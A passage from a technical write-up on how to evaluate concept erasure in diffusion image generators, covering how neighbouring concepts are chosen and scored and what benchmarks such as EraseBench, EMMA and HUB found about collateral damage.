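where $\beta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Images of the target become rarer, and the others keep their proportions relative to one another. This works well if the original model sometimes draws the church and lake without much of the painter's style. It works less well for Mickey, because the few pictures without him may be failures that also lack the burger.

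The two approaches get similar CLIP scores. Concept Ablation, which trains the model to draw a chosen substitute, removed Van Gogh's style from 95% of images and scored 27.6 on the same prompts, while TILDE scored 27.1 at the same removal rate. Looking at the images, or checking what replaced the target, would be more informative.

Refusals need a separate count. If a model returns a blank image for 30% of prompts and keeps 90% of the harmless elements in the rest, its overall retention is 63%. Reporting only the 63% makes deliberate refusals look like damage, while reporting only the 90% hides how often users get nothing. Users also can't tell from a blank image whether the developer intended it or the edit broke the model, so a developer who wants refusals would do better to add a filter that explains them.

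## Choosing the neighboring concepts

There is no standard list of neighboring concepts, and the choice can affect how much damage an evaluator finds. After erasing "cat", an evaluator may find little damage when asking for a lynx, a tiger and a leopard, but a lot when asking for a kitten and a Siamese. Either result could be reported as accuracy on neighbor concepts. Researchers have chosen neighbors in at least five ways: from a taxonomy, from a language model, from text embeddings, from the generator's internal activity, and by erasing the target and checking which other concepts are damaged.

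### Taxonomies and written lists

ImageNet arranges its categories in a hierarchy, so a category's siblings (those with the same parent) can serve as its neighbors. Everyone who uses the hierarchy gets the same list, and a standard ImageNet classifier can score the pictures. But the hierarchy groups things by kind, not appearance. Guns and cameras are in different branches, although Co-Erasing badly damaged images of cameras when it erased gun. ImageNet's coverage is also uneven, with over 100 dog breeds but no painters or cartoon characters.

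Fine-grained collections contain many classes from one branch. In 2025, Thakral and colleagues tested erasure on sets of dogs, birds and flowers. Within each set, nearly every class is a sibling of every other. Such sets are useful for detecting damage close to the target, but can't be used to detect damage in another branch.

A language model can list neighbors for any concept, including styles and people, but it tends to include some that are too close. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for 100 objects that resemble a cassette player but aren't one, and made similar lists for other targets. Their erasure method, AGE, redirects a concept's name to a related concept chosen from such a list. For church, AGE chose "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and the edited model still drew churches. With ChatGPT's lists, a classifier's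 top five guesses omitted the erased class in only 41.84% of images, compared with 93.48% when AGE chose from ImageNet's category names.

That experiment was about choosing substitutes, but the same fault would make a test unreliable. If "chapel" is on the list of concepts to preserve, a model that can no longer generate churches at all will lose points for also failing to generate chapels. Someone has to read the list and remove such entries.

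### Similarity inside the model

Comparing text embeddings is the automatic method that takes the least compute. The evaluator computes the cosine similarity between the target's embedding and the embedding of each word in a vocabulary, then keeps the closest words. Bui and colleagues used this to cut their vocabularies to 100 candidates per target. The method suits UCE particularly well because the overlap between embeddings appears directly in the formula for how far UCE moves other words. CLIP's vocabulary is a poor place to search because many of its 49,408 entries aren't meaningful words.

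Text similarity can also miss damage that arises later in the generator. Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap between concepts in the embeddings from T5, a text encoder used by FLUX, for any of their five targets. Yet when they erased dog, cat and castle from FLUX, the neighbors lost about 60% of their accuracy, while unrelated controls lost less than 5%.

For Stable Diffusion, the same researchers looked for neighbors inside the U-Net:

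1. For each target, they chose ten plausible candidates and three unrelated controls.
2. They put each concept's name into the same 50 prompt templates and recorded the output of one cross-attention layer halfway through denoising.
3. They averaged the 50 recordings for each concept and measured the cosine distance between every pair of averages.
4. They kept the candidates whose distance to the target fell in the smallest quarter of all the distances in the pool.

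In a separate comparison of ten concepts, horse was 0.158 from pony and 0.329 from donkey, while castle was more than 0.65 from every animal. The lists of neighbors changed little when the researchers took the recordings at other denoising steps, but changed much more with the cutoff. Moving the cutoff from the smallest tenth of distances to the smallest half raised the number of neighbors from three to nine for horse and from one to nine for castle.

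This method can only choose from the candidates someone has included. It also needs access to the model's internals, and FLUX has no equivalent cross-attention layer to record.

### Erasing the target to see what breaks

The most direct method is to erase the target and test many other concepts. Bui and colleagues did this with NetFive, a set of 25 ImageNet categories in five groups. To build each group, they generated 500 images of an anchor concept and ran a classifier on them. They then picked four related concepts from those that appeared most often in the classifier's top ten predictions.

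| Anchor | Related concepts (images of the anchor, out of 500, in which each was a top-ten guess) |
|---|---|
| English springer | Clumber spaniel (315), English setter (160), Blenheim spaniel (45), Border collie (39) |
| Garbage truck | Moving van (244), fire engine (188), ambulance (97), school bus (33) |
| French horn | Bassoon (327), trombone (210), oboe (199), saxophone (38) |
| Church | Monastery (445), bell cote (274), dome (134), library (17) |
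| Cassette player | Polaroid camera (78), loudspeaker (51), typewriter keyboard (19), projector (9) |

The classifier confused churches with monasteries in most images but cassette players with projectors in almost none, so "related" means quite different things in different groups. The classifier also can't distinguish concepts that look alike from concepts that appear together, so it may suggest "dome" for a picture of a church because the church has one.

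To measure the effect of an erasure, Bui and colleagues generated 500 images of each concept and counted the share in which that concept was among the classifier's five best guesses. Call this share $G_0(c_j)$ for the original model and $G_{c_e}(c_j)$ after erasing $c_e$. The effect of erasing $c_e$ on $c_j$ is the drop,

$$\Delta(c_e, c_j) = G_0(c_j) - G_{c_e}(c_j).$$

Bui and colleagues first erased each concept by training the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. Erasing English springer reduced its score to zero and sharply lowered the scores of the other four dogs, but almost all scores outside the group were unchanged. Other erasures gave the same pattern, which the researchers call *locality*. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, gun or nudity had little effect on any of the groups, and the pattern also held on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

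The two exceptions were bell cote and oboe, whose scores fell whatever concept the researchers erased, even dog. The original model had drawn both poorly, scoring roughly 60% when most concepts were near 100%, and one of its pictures for "oboe" showed a man. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two exceptions were bell cote and projector. A picture that the classifier only just recognizes probably needs only a small change to be misclassified.

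Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Some of the asymmetry must come from the fragile concepts, which any edit easily harms.

Locality may partly reflect a lenient score. A concept that starts near 100% on a top-five count can become noticeably less recognizable before its score drops. When Bui and colleagues counted only the classifier's first guess, or used its confidence, they found a similar but less pronounced pattern. They acknowledge that these measures detect weak effects on unrelated concepts.

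It also weakens when the editor removes many concepts at once. Bui and colleagues erased all 25 NetFive concepts together and tested 75 others, 25 similar to the erased ones and 50 unrelated. They found the similar ones with ImageNet's hierarchy and web searches. After ESD, average top-five accuracy fell from 98% to 61% on the similar concepts and from 96% to 78% on the unrelated ones. The hierarchy did not reliably predict how much accuracy a concept would lose. The relatives chosen for the dogs, such as Chihuahua and red fox, fell only from 100% to 94.4%, while furniture, supposedly unrelated, fell from 96.8% to 64.6%.

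The damage depends on the edit as well as the target. Bui and colleagues tried seven replacements for each anchor, including a synonym, a close relative, a broader term and an empty prompt. Redirecting English springer to Clumber spaniel preserved other concepts better than redirecting it to "dog" or to nothing. An evaluator who chooses neighbors by checking which concepts one method damages may therefore miss concepts that another method damages, and the test will be biased against the first method. Combining the lists from several methods reduces this bias.

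Testing each erasure on 25 concepts takes 12,500 images, so a full 25-by-25 map takes 312,500. Screening more concepts with fewer images per concept saves time, but some neighbors will then be selected by chance. If an evaluator screens 200 undamaged concepts with 50 independent images per concept from both the original and the erased model, and true accuracy is 90% throughout, about seven concepts will appear to fall by 12 points or more. The final test needs new images, because reusing the screening images would count those chance drops as damage.

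### Groups of easily confused concepts

*Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) puts the concepts to erase and the concepts to keep in the same group. Its benchmark, ImageNet-Confuse5, contains five sets of visually similar categories that Stable Diffusion can draw reliably.

| Group | Targets | Concepts that should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Golden retriever, Labrador retriever | German shepherd, Chesapeake Bay retriever, pug |
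| Cats | Tabby, tiger cat | Persian, Siamese, Egyptian cat |
| Fruit | Orange, lemon | Pomegranate, fig, Granny Smith |
| Boats | Yawl, lifeboat | Speedboat, catamaran, schooner |
| Balls | Soccer ball, volleyball | Tennis ball, rugby ball, ping-pong ball |

The original model scored 83.9% on the targets and 86.6% on the survivors. ESD reduced these scores to 55.6% and 57.7%, and UCE reduced them to 2.9% and 5.6%. None of the seven existing methods widened the original model's gap between the two groups. Deng and colleagues' new method, ScaPre, scored 5.8% on the targets and 76.3% on the survivors.

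The figures for the existing methods need to be rerun independently because two different methods agree remarkably closely. A method labeled SP scores between 0.5 and 0.7 points below ESD on all 25 concepts.

Parts of the groups are also easier tests than their name suggests. Golden and Labrador retrievers are each other's most obvious neighbors, but both are targets, so the benchmark never measures whether a model can still generate one after the other is erased. A pug is not especially easy to mistake for a retriever. The Chesapeake Bay retriever is a harder test, and its score should be reported separately instead of making up a third of the group's average.

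### Where the target ends

The hardest choice is whether a candidate is a neighbor at all. EraseBench, the benchmark that Amara and colleagues introduced, counts kitten as something that should vanish with cat. Wang and colleagues list kitten among the neighbors that should survive. The same picture can therefore pass one test and fail the other:

| Picture made from "a kitten" after erasing cat | If a kitten counts as a cat | If a kitten counts as a neighbor |
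|---|---|---|
| A kitten | Failed removal | Successful retention |
| A puppy | Successful removal | Damage |
| An adult cat | Failed removal | Damage |

The neighbor lists that Wang and colleagues use include several subtypes of the target concept, such as kitten. They calculate the neighbor score by dividing the erased model's accuracy on each neighbor by the original model's, then averaging the results. The last column below gives the highest possible score for a method that removes every subtype of the target and leaves everything else intact.

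| Target | Neighbors to preserve | Subtypes | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | Fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 0 of 6 | 100% |
| Cat | Kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 1 of 5 | 80% |
| Horse | Pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 4 of 7 | 43% |
| Bear | Grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 4 of 5 | 20% |
| Dog | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 5 of 5 | 0% |

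A method that removed every dog would score zero on the dog list. STEREO kept less than 2% of the original accuracy on that list, which is either severe damage or almost complete removal.

The targets rank in the same order here as on the study's measure of how much each overlaps with its neighbors inside the model. Some of the damage the study links to overlap could therefore be successful removal of subtypes. That can't explain all of the damage, because STEREO kept only 32% on castle, which has no subtypes on its list.

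Wang and colleagues don't apply one rule throughout. When they set up SAFREE to erase a concept, they included "sub-breeds" among the terms to suppress, yet the dog test penalizes a method for losing the ability to generate beagles. In another experiment, they treat "stallion" as a synonym for "horse".

Bui and colleagues made the opposite mistake and counted too many words as synonyms. They looked for candidates with ChatGPT, a thesaurus and image searches, and accepted a word if the classifier's top five guesses included the target for more than half of the images generated from that word. This rule accepted "paraglider" for parachute and "Welsh springer spaniel" for English springer. The Welsh springer spaniel is a different breed, and the classifier's first guess was English springer for only 2.5% of its images. Counting it as a synonym would mean scoring the loss of a neighboring concept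 as a success.

### Sorting the candidates before scoring

Two questions settle most cases. For kitten, they are "Is every kitten a cat?" and "Is every cat a kitten?"

- **Synonyms** get a yes to both, as "house cat" does if the target is the domestic animal. They should vanish, so they belong in the removal test.
- **Subtypes** get a yes only to the first. Kitten, tabby and Siamese are subtypes of cat, and they should normally vanish too.
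- **Siblings** get a no to both but are the same kind of thing, such as lynx or dog. They should survive.
- **Associates** also get a no to both, but are linked to the target by setting or appearance. A scratching post is an associate of cat, and a camera is an associate of gun. They should survive as well.

A broader term such as "animal" gets a yes only to the second question, and it should survive.

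Subtypes ordinarily count as part of the target, since a model that draws kittens on request hasn't stopped drawing cats. But the reason for the erasure can change whether they should. A developer who removes a car model for trademark reasons needs to remove every version of it, while someone studying how an edit spreads from a single word may want to treat "kitten" as a neighboring concept. If the evaluator reports subtypes separately, readers can apply either rule.

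The evaluator has to decide what some words mean before classifying them. A tiger is a subtype if "cat" covers the whole cat family and a sibling if it means the pet. A "cub" may be a young bear or a young lion. A keep is part of a castle, so a model that has lost castles can hardly draw one convincingly. The evaluator should write these decisions down before seeing any of the erased model's output, because afterwards it is tempting to reclassify a failed neighbor as a subtype.

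### Checks before the test

The original model has to draw each neighboring concept reliably. A minimum accuracy of perhaps 80%, set in advance, would have excluded oboe and bell cote from NetFive. However, concepts that the model draws less reliably may be the first that users lose, so they belong in a separate table.

The scorer must also be able to distinguish the neighbor from the target, and running it on the original model's images of both shows whether it can. Wang and colleagues score each image by its best match among 65 labels, which include both "dog" and "labrador". If an erased model draws a labrador when prompted for a dog, the image can therefore count as evidence that "dog" has been erased. A top-five count may instead give a model credit for drawing an English springer when prompted for a Clumber spaniel, because the classifier often lists both breeds.

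A test of an erasure method isn't fair if it uses the same neighboring concepts that the method was tuned on. AGE searches a vocabulary for concepts close to the target and trains the model to preserve the ones it selects. In one experiment, accuracy on the classes to be preserved was 94.4% when the vocabulary was ImageNet's category names and 85.4% when it was 3,000 common English words. The test classes were ImageNet categories, so AGE may have trained the model to preserve some of them directly. The difference could also arise because ImageNet's names are more precise than common words. Setting aside some sibling concepts for testing before tuning begins would prevent this overlap.

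Finally, the test needs unrelated controls, which ImageNet-Confuse5 lacks. UCE's score of 5.6% on the survivors could mean that UCE can't separate lemons from figs, or that the edited model can no longer draw much at all. General damage is a serious possibility, because UCE's CLIP score on COCO fell from 31.43 to 28.04, and in Bui and colleagues' test with 25 erased concepts, it scored almost zero even on unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues used three controls per target, from a pool that included cactus, jellyfish and melon. More would be safer, and the original model should draw the controls about as well as it draws the neighbors. If the controls are as fragile as the oboe, their scores will fall after any edit and make local damage look general.

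## Scoring neighbors, and what the tests have found

After generating pictures of the neighbors, an evaluator needs to check whether a picture made from "donkey" shows a donkey. Some papers don't include this check. Upman's tests on Pikachu, dogs and legislators, for example, used FID, which can show that pictures changed but not whether they still contain the right thing. Most evaluators use an automatic scorer that recognizes the content, and report the share of pictures that pass.

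### Three kinds of scorer

A classifier trained on labeled pictures can recognize only the categories it was trained on. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) points out that no classifier could cover everything an image generator can draw, so evaluators need a different one for each kind of concept. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) used one classifier for COCO's objects, others for 2,300 celebrities and 129 art styles, and an object detector for 30 brand logos.

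CLIP can choose among any labels the evaluator writes down. It compares the picture's embedding $v_x$ with the embedding $t_\ell$ of every label $\ell$ on a list $L$, and picks the closest:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\max_{\ell \in L}\ \cos(v_x, t_\ell).$$

The picture passes if CLIP picks the label that matches the concept in the prompt. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP had no special training on those labels.

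A VQA scorer answers a question such as "Is there a donkey in the image?" It judges each concept separately, so a picture of a donkey beside a horse can count for both. The question can also be open-ended. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) asked a vision-language model to name the celebrity in each picture without a list to choose from. This rules out lucky guesses, but even an accurate picture is marked wrong if the model can't recognize the celebrity.

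In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave their vision-language model three reference pictures of the concept, made by the original generator, then asked it whether the concept appeared in a new picture. This detector was right about 83% of the time on collections of Disney characters and art styles.

Errors of that size make damage look smaller than it is. Suppose a scorer accepts a fraction $t$ of the pictures that show the concept and wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of those that don't. If the true accuracy is $a$, the measured accuracy is

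$$f + (t - f)\,a.$$

With $t = 0.83$ and $f = 0.17$, a real fall from 90% to 60% would appear as a fall from 76% to 57%.

The evaluator can estimate $t$ and $f$ by running the scorer on pictures with known content, but the pictures need to be hard enough. Wang and colleagues tested their CLIP classifier on 100 images of each of their five targets. It recognized 97.0% of them and had a false-positive rate of 0.55%. But false positives could come only from images of the other four targets, so the test measured errors such as mistaking a castle for a dog. Mistaking a wolf for a dog is much more likely, and matters more when scoring neighbors.

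Wang and colleagues also argue that classifier error can't differ between methods, since the same classifier scores them all. I don't think this follows, because erasure methods produce different kinds of faulty pictures, and the classifier may accept some kinds more often than others.

### How the label list changes the result

Adding a label to CLIP's list can never raise the accuracy of a concept already on it, because a label that scores highest on the longer list would also score highest on the shorter one. Suppose a picture made from "sheep" has a similarity of 0.27 with "sheep", 0.25 with "goat" and 0.28 with "bighorn sheep". It passes if the list contains only "sheep" and "goat", but fails if "bighorn sheep" is added. Published lists differ greatly in length. Wang and colleagues used 65 labels, while *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*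 used 200.

Results from EraseBench, the benchmark by Amara and colleagues, probably show this effect. CLIP recognized the original model's pictures of a "Nubian goat" 98% of the time and a "Boer goat" 94% of the time, but a plain "goat" only 37% of the time. Since the model draws two breeds so reliably, it can presumably draw an ordinary goat too, and CLIP most likely gave many of those pictures a breed label.

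Attempts to erase "seal" raised its score from 53% in the original model to 68% with ESD and 74% with UCE. Perhaps the edits made the animals look less like any particular species, so the general label was the top match more often.

A good list contains the target, the neighbors, the controls and anything else the erased model is likely to draw instead. If the target is missing, a horse drawn in place of a donkey may still get the label "donkey" because no other label fits better. If the list includes subtypes, the evaluator should accept "Nubian goat" as a correct answer for "goat". Every model in a comparison needs the same list, and readers need to see it.

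### Dividing by the original model's accuracy

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used an ImageNet classifier to score objects and a style classifier to score art in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* On concepts unrelated to the target, average accuracy was 75.0% after erasure with UCE and 52.8% with STEREO. UCE did less damage, but the paper's table gives no score for the original model, so we can't tell whether UCE caused almost no loss or a serious one.

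The *retention ratio* solves this by dividing the erased model's accuracy on a concept $c$ by the original model's:

$$R(c) = \frac{A_{\text{erased}}(c)}{A_{\text{original}}(c)}.$$

The table shows why this matters, using the EraseBench scores for three neighbors after UCE erased goat.

| Neighbor | Original model | Erased model | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 99% | 37% | 37% |
| Ibex | 46% | 40% | 87% |
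| Bighorn sheep | 99% | 96% | 97% |

The erased model has similarly low accuracy on sheep and ibexes, but almost all of the measured damage from the edit was to sheep. Accuracy on ibexes was already low before the edit, because either the original model was poor at generating them or CLIP was poor at recognizing them.

If the scorer misses the same fraction of correct pictures from both models, the ratio also cancels that error. It doesn't cancel false positives, which in the earlier example would raise the measured ratio to 57/76, or 75%, when the true ratio is 67%.

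Ratios can exceed 100%. After UCE erased seal, accuracy on walrus rose from 77% to 87%, a ratio of 113%. This could be chance, or the edit may have stopped the model from drawing seals when asked for walruses. Evaluators should report such cases separately, since averaging them in would offset real losses on other neighbors.

### How many pictures, and how many neighbors

A score from a limited number of pictures needs an interval around it. The usual approximation works badly near 0% and 100%, where many of these scores lie, so the Wilson interval is a better choice. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ from $n$ pictures, it is

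$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The sample sizes in the table are typical of published tests.

| Pictures per concept | Example | 95% interval for an observed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Holistic Unlearning Benchmark | 60% to 98% |
| 100 | EraseBench | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) | 85% to 93% |

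With 100 pictures from each model, a fall from 90% to 80% is only just distinguishable from chance variation. Ratios are noisier when the original model is weak. At that sample size, the interval for the ibex ratio runs from roughly 63% to 120%, compared with 29% to 48% for sheep.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume the pictures are independent. EraseBench uses about ten prompts per concept and ten pictures per prompt, and a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again. If the correlation between pictures from the same prompt is 0.2, which is a guess, 100 pictures carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval for 90% widens to between 76% and 96%. Using more prompts with fewer pictures each would narrow the interval.

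Averaging over neighbors reduces noise but can hide the complete loss of one neighbor, just as averaging over COCO captions can. If ten neighbors each score 90% and one drops to zero, the average falls only to 81%.

On EraseBench, UCE's average over similar objects fell by only 2.3 points, from 85.0% to 82.7%, even though sheep fell by 62. The per-concept tables cover nine of the 40 neighbors in this group, and those nine lost 129 points in total. If every concept has equal weight, that loss alone would lower the average by 3.2 points, so the other 31 must have gained slightly on average and hidden part of the damage.

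Reporting the worst neighbor's score alongside the average would expose a loss like this. But the lowest of many scores will be somewhat low by chance. If 40 undamaged neighbors each had a true accuracy of 90% and were tested on 100 independent pictures, the lowest score would typically be about 83% or 84%.

### How much the neighbors lose

EraseBench, by Amara and colleagues at Google, McGill and Rice, covers over 100 concepts. They used five methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested four kinds of neighbor: objects that look similar, such as tigers after erasing cat; artists with a similar style; concepts that people often mention together, such as lock and key; and close relatives such as goldfish and guppy, which they label "subset-superset". They scored the pictures with CLIP, and the table gives CLIP's accuracy on three of the four kinds.

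| Method | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

Accuracy fell most on artists, where Receler kept only a third of the original accuracy, compared with about three quarters on similar objects. On the "subset-superset" group, Receler reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 36.7%, while MACE scored 66.9% and AdvUnlearn 60.1%.

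Some of these losses may be successful removal, since the benchmark counts panda as a neighbor of bear and sundae as a neighbor of ice cream. It also lists violin as a neighbor of emerald, which must be a mistake. But panda is one of 40 similar objects, so losing it completely would lower the average by at most 2.5 points, and such cases can't explain a 20-point fall.

The damage seems concentrated near the target. In the published results for cat, goat and seal, every method still scored 100% on two controls, "hot air balloon" and "house". Both are easy to recognize, though, so mild damage probably wouldn't lower their scores.

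The methods also damaged different neighbors. After AdvUnlearn erased goat, the model scored 95% on sheep and 14% on ibex, whereas UCE's model scored 37% on sheep and 40% on ibex. If a test included only one of these animals, the choice of animal would determine which method ranked first.

*EMMA* compares similar and unrelated concepts more systematically. For each target, Wei and colleagues tested five similar concepts suggested by ChatGPT against concepts picked at random from the same domain. The original model drew both groups about equally well, so a larger drop in quality among the similar concepts must come from the erasure.

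| Method | Random objects | Similar objects | Random styles | Similar styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.4% | 94.5% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| Concept Ablation | 94.4% | 94.2% | 39.5% | 27.7% |
| ESD | 87.8% | 74.6% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| UCE | 93.4% | 86.0% | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| MACE | 91.6% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 58.1% |

A test with only random objects would have shown a drop of one percentage point for UCE and three for MACE. On similar objects, the drops were about 9 and 15 points. Concept Ablation's excellent result on objects means little because it barely erased them. The target still appeared in 83.5% of pictures generated from its name.

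After several edits, accuracy rose on the celebrities the model was meant to keep. With MACE, it went from 78.7% to 89.9% on random celebrities. The original model took 2.5 seconds per picture, while UCE's took 14.7 seconds on objects. Wei and colleagues present the slowdown as a drawback of erasure, but UCE only changes the values of existing weights, which shouldn't slow the model down at all. This suggests to me that the erased models ran with different software or settings, which could also explain the rise in accuracy. The comparison between random and similar concepts is safer, because both groups of pictures come from the same erased model.

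### A high overall score despite heavy damage

EraseBench combines removal and retention into one number, a harmonic mean. If $E$ is the accuracy on the target, $G$ the accuracy on its synonyms and subtypes, and $S$ the accuracy on neighbors, all in percent, the published values match

$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100 - E} + \dfrac{1}{100 - G} + \dfrac{1}{S}}.$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any of its parts is low, so a method can't make up for one failure with success elsewhere. But two of the three parts measure removal. For similar objects, the results are:

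| Method | Target accuracy $E$ | Synonym accuracy $G$ | Neighbor accuracy $S$ | Harmonic mean $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 77.58 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 69.88 |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 69.83 |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 61.70 |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 49.32 |

Receler ranks first even though it lost about 20 points on neighbors, and UCE, which preserved neighbors far better than any other method, ranks last. Without any damage to neighbors, Receler's harmonic mean would have been 85.4, so the damage lowered its score by less than 8 points. Receler would have tied with UCE only if its neighbor accuracy had fallen to 26.7%.

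Penalizing UCE is justified because the edited model still drew most of the synonyms. But the harmonic mean doesn't show how much collateral damage an edit caused. Measuring that requires $S$ by itself, preferably divided by the original model's value.

The formula doesn't always put UCE last. On paired concepts, UCE removed the target's synonyms better and came first with 77.88.

### Recognizable pictures that look worse

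A picture with a misshapen leg or a smeared face can still pass a recognition test. To detect such flaws, Amara and colleagues used RAHF, a model trained on people's ratings of generated images. It scores each picture separately on visible faults and visual appeal, and higher is better for both.

| Neighbors of | Measure | Original model | UCE | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Freedom from faults | 87.7 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.6 |
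| Cat | Visual appeal | 80.9 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Goat | Freedom from faults | 83.2 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Goat | Visual appeal | 78.4 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 70.1 |

UCE's advantage over the other methods is much smaller here, and it had the lowest fault score of the three on cat's neighbors. Amara and colleagues describe misaligned body parts, cropped animals and blur. When the target was lock, the fault scores also fell but visual appeal didn't, so the two measures are worth reporting separately.

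People noticed the difference too. Eleven participants each compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that should have survived, with one picture in each pair from the original model and one from UCE's. They judged the original's pictures better overall and less distorted. They also favored the original on how well the pictures matched the prompt, but those answers were closer to neutral. This fits the other results, in which UCE's model usually draws the right thing but with lower quality.

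Amara and colleagues also checked for missing content with Gecko, a VQA scorer similar to TIFA. On prompts for concepts that should survive, the score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 after UCE, 67.9 after MACE and 68.6 after AdvUnlearn. These drops are statistically significant but much smaller than those in CLIP accuracy. One likely reason is that the score also covers the rest of the prompt. If a prompt describes a tiger, a rocky outcrop and a blue sky, an image missing only the tiger still matches the prompt on most of the scorer's questions.

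Prompts for visually similar objects gave a different ranking from the main CLIP results when images were scored with Gecko questions about whether an object was present. AdvUnlearn scored 83.1%, UCE 80.3% and MACE 67.1%. The ranking probably reversed because the Gecko test covered only a few targets, not because the scorers disagree. AdvUnlearn also comes first in the published CLIP scores for six neighbors of cat and goat, with an average of 75% to UCE's 67% and MACE's 64%.

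### Asking for colors, sizes and materials

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested neighbors with more detailed prompts in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Their benchmark, SEE, describes 79 COCO objects by size, color and material. Each attribute has three possible values or can be left out, so using every combination gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four pictures per prompt, using the same seeds for every model.

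Accuracy on everything outside the target and its variants fell steeply:

| Method | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL | BLIP | Florence-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 66.9% | 67.5% | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| RECE | 57.6% | 59.6% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| MACE | 55.5% | 57.9% | 57.4% | 56.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 54.9% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 55.1% |
| ESD | 53.9% | 55.6% | 55.0% | 53.4% |
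| SPM | 53.3% | 55.1% | 54.5% | 53.0% |

All four scorers rank the methods in the same order, and their scores differ by no more than about 3 points, even though CLIP chose among labels and the other three answered yes-or-no questions. The scorer can matter more in other tests, as it did when SigLIP replaced CLIP in computing the CARE score.

Accuracy fell more for concepts closer to the target. Saha and colleagues measured closeness by the cosine similarity between CLIP text embeddings and by the number of attributes that would have to change to turn one description into the other, and found the same pattern with both. After erasing "blue couch", for example, all the methods they illustrate failed to draw a blue chair.

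SEE also tests for *attribute leakage*, where an attribute meant for one object appears on another. The prompt gives the target an attribute and adds a harmless object, as in "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". The scorer then checks whether the plant is blue.

The original model made this mistake in 35.0% of pictures, as measured by CLIP. After erasure, the rate ranged from 52.1% for UCE to 61.1% for SPM. Saha and colleagues looked at the cross-attention maps, which show where in the picture each word acts. In one example, the erased model no longer drew a wooden bench, and the word "wooden" acted on a bird instead, so the model drew a wooden bird.

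This mechanism is plausible because removing the bench doesn't remove the word "wooden" from the prompt. But the experiment doesn't show whether leakage is specific to the target. Someone could check by prompting the model with couches erased for "a blue bench and a potted plant". If the plant turns blue just as often, the edit has damaged the model's ability to assign attributes in general.

SEE's results for ESD, SPM and AdvUnlearn need an independent check. According to the paper's limitations section, the study excludes methods based on fine-tuning, yet its tables include all three.

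### Neighbors that share only a color

A list of related animals or artists can miss damage to things that resemble the target in only one way. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB) checks for this damage with a test that Moon and colleagues call "pinpoint-ness". For each of 33 targets, they use CLIP to find the 100 closest words in WordNet, a large database of English words. The model generates ten pictures for each word, from prompts such as "a photo of banana", and the score is the share of pictures that contain the requested thing.

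The table averages results across celebrities, art styles, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. The retention ratios are calculated from the published scores. The FIDs compare pictures made from COCO captions with real photographs.

| Method | Pinpoint-ness | Retention ratio | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.592 | 100% | 13.2 |
| UCE | 0.535 | 90% | 13.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.528 | 89% | 14.2 |
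| SLD | 0.502 | 85% | 16.6 |
| Receler | 0.316 | 53% | 15.2 |
| MACE | 0.306 | 52% | 15.3 |
| ESD | 0.260 | 44% | 14.5 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.131 | 22% | 32.6 |

FID identifies the worst method, Selective Amnesia, but does little to distinguish the rest. Concept Ablation and ESD differ by only 0.3 on FID, yet one kept 89% of the original accuracy and the other 44%. When MACE erased celebrities, FID improved slightly, from 13.20 to 12.98, while pinpoint-ness halved from 0.482 to 0.241.

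When Pikachu is erased, the test finds damage to fruit, which someone compiling a list of Pikachu's neighbors would probably leave out. The original model drew a recognizable banana in eight pictures out of ten. After the erasure, that fell to six with UCE, four with MACE, two with ESD and one with Receler. Some of MACE's bananas were the wrong color, and Moon and colleagues conclude that the edit removed color features along with Pikachu. Recognizable lemons fell from nine out of ten to three with ESD and one with Receler.

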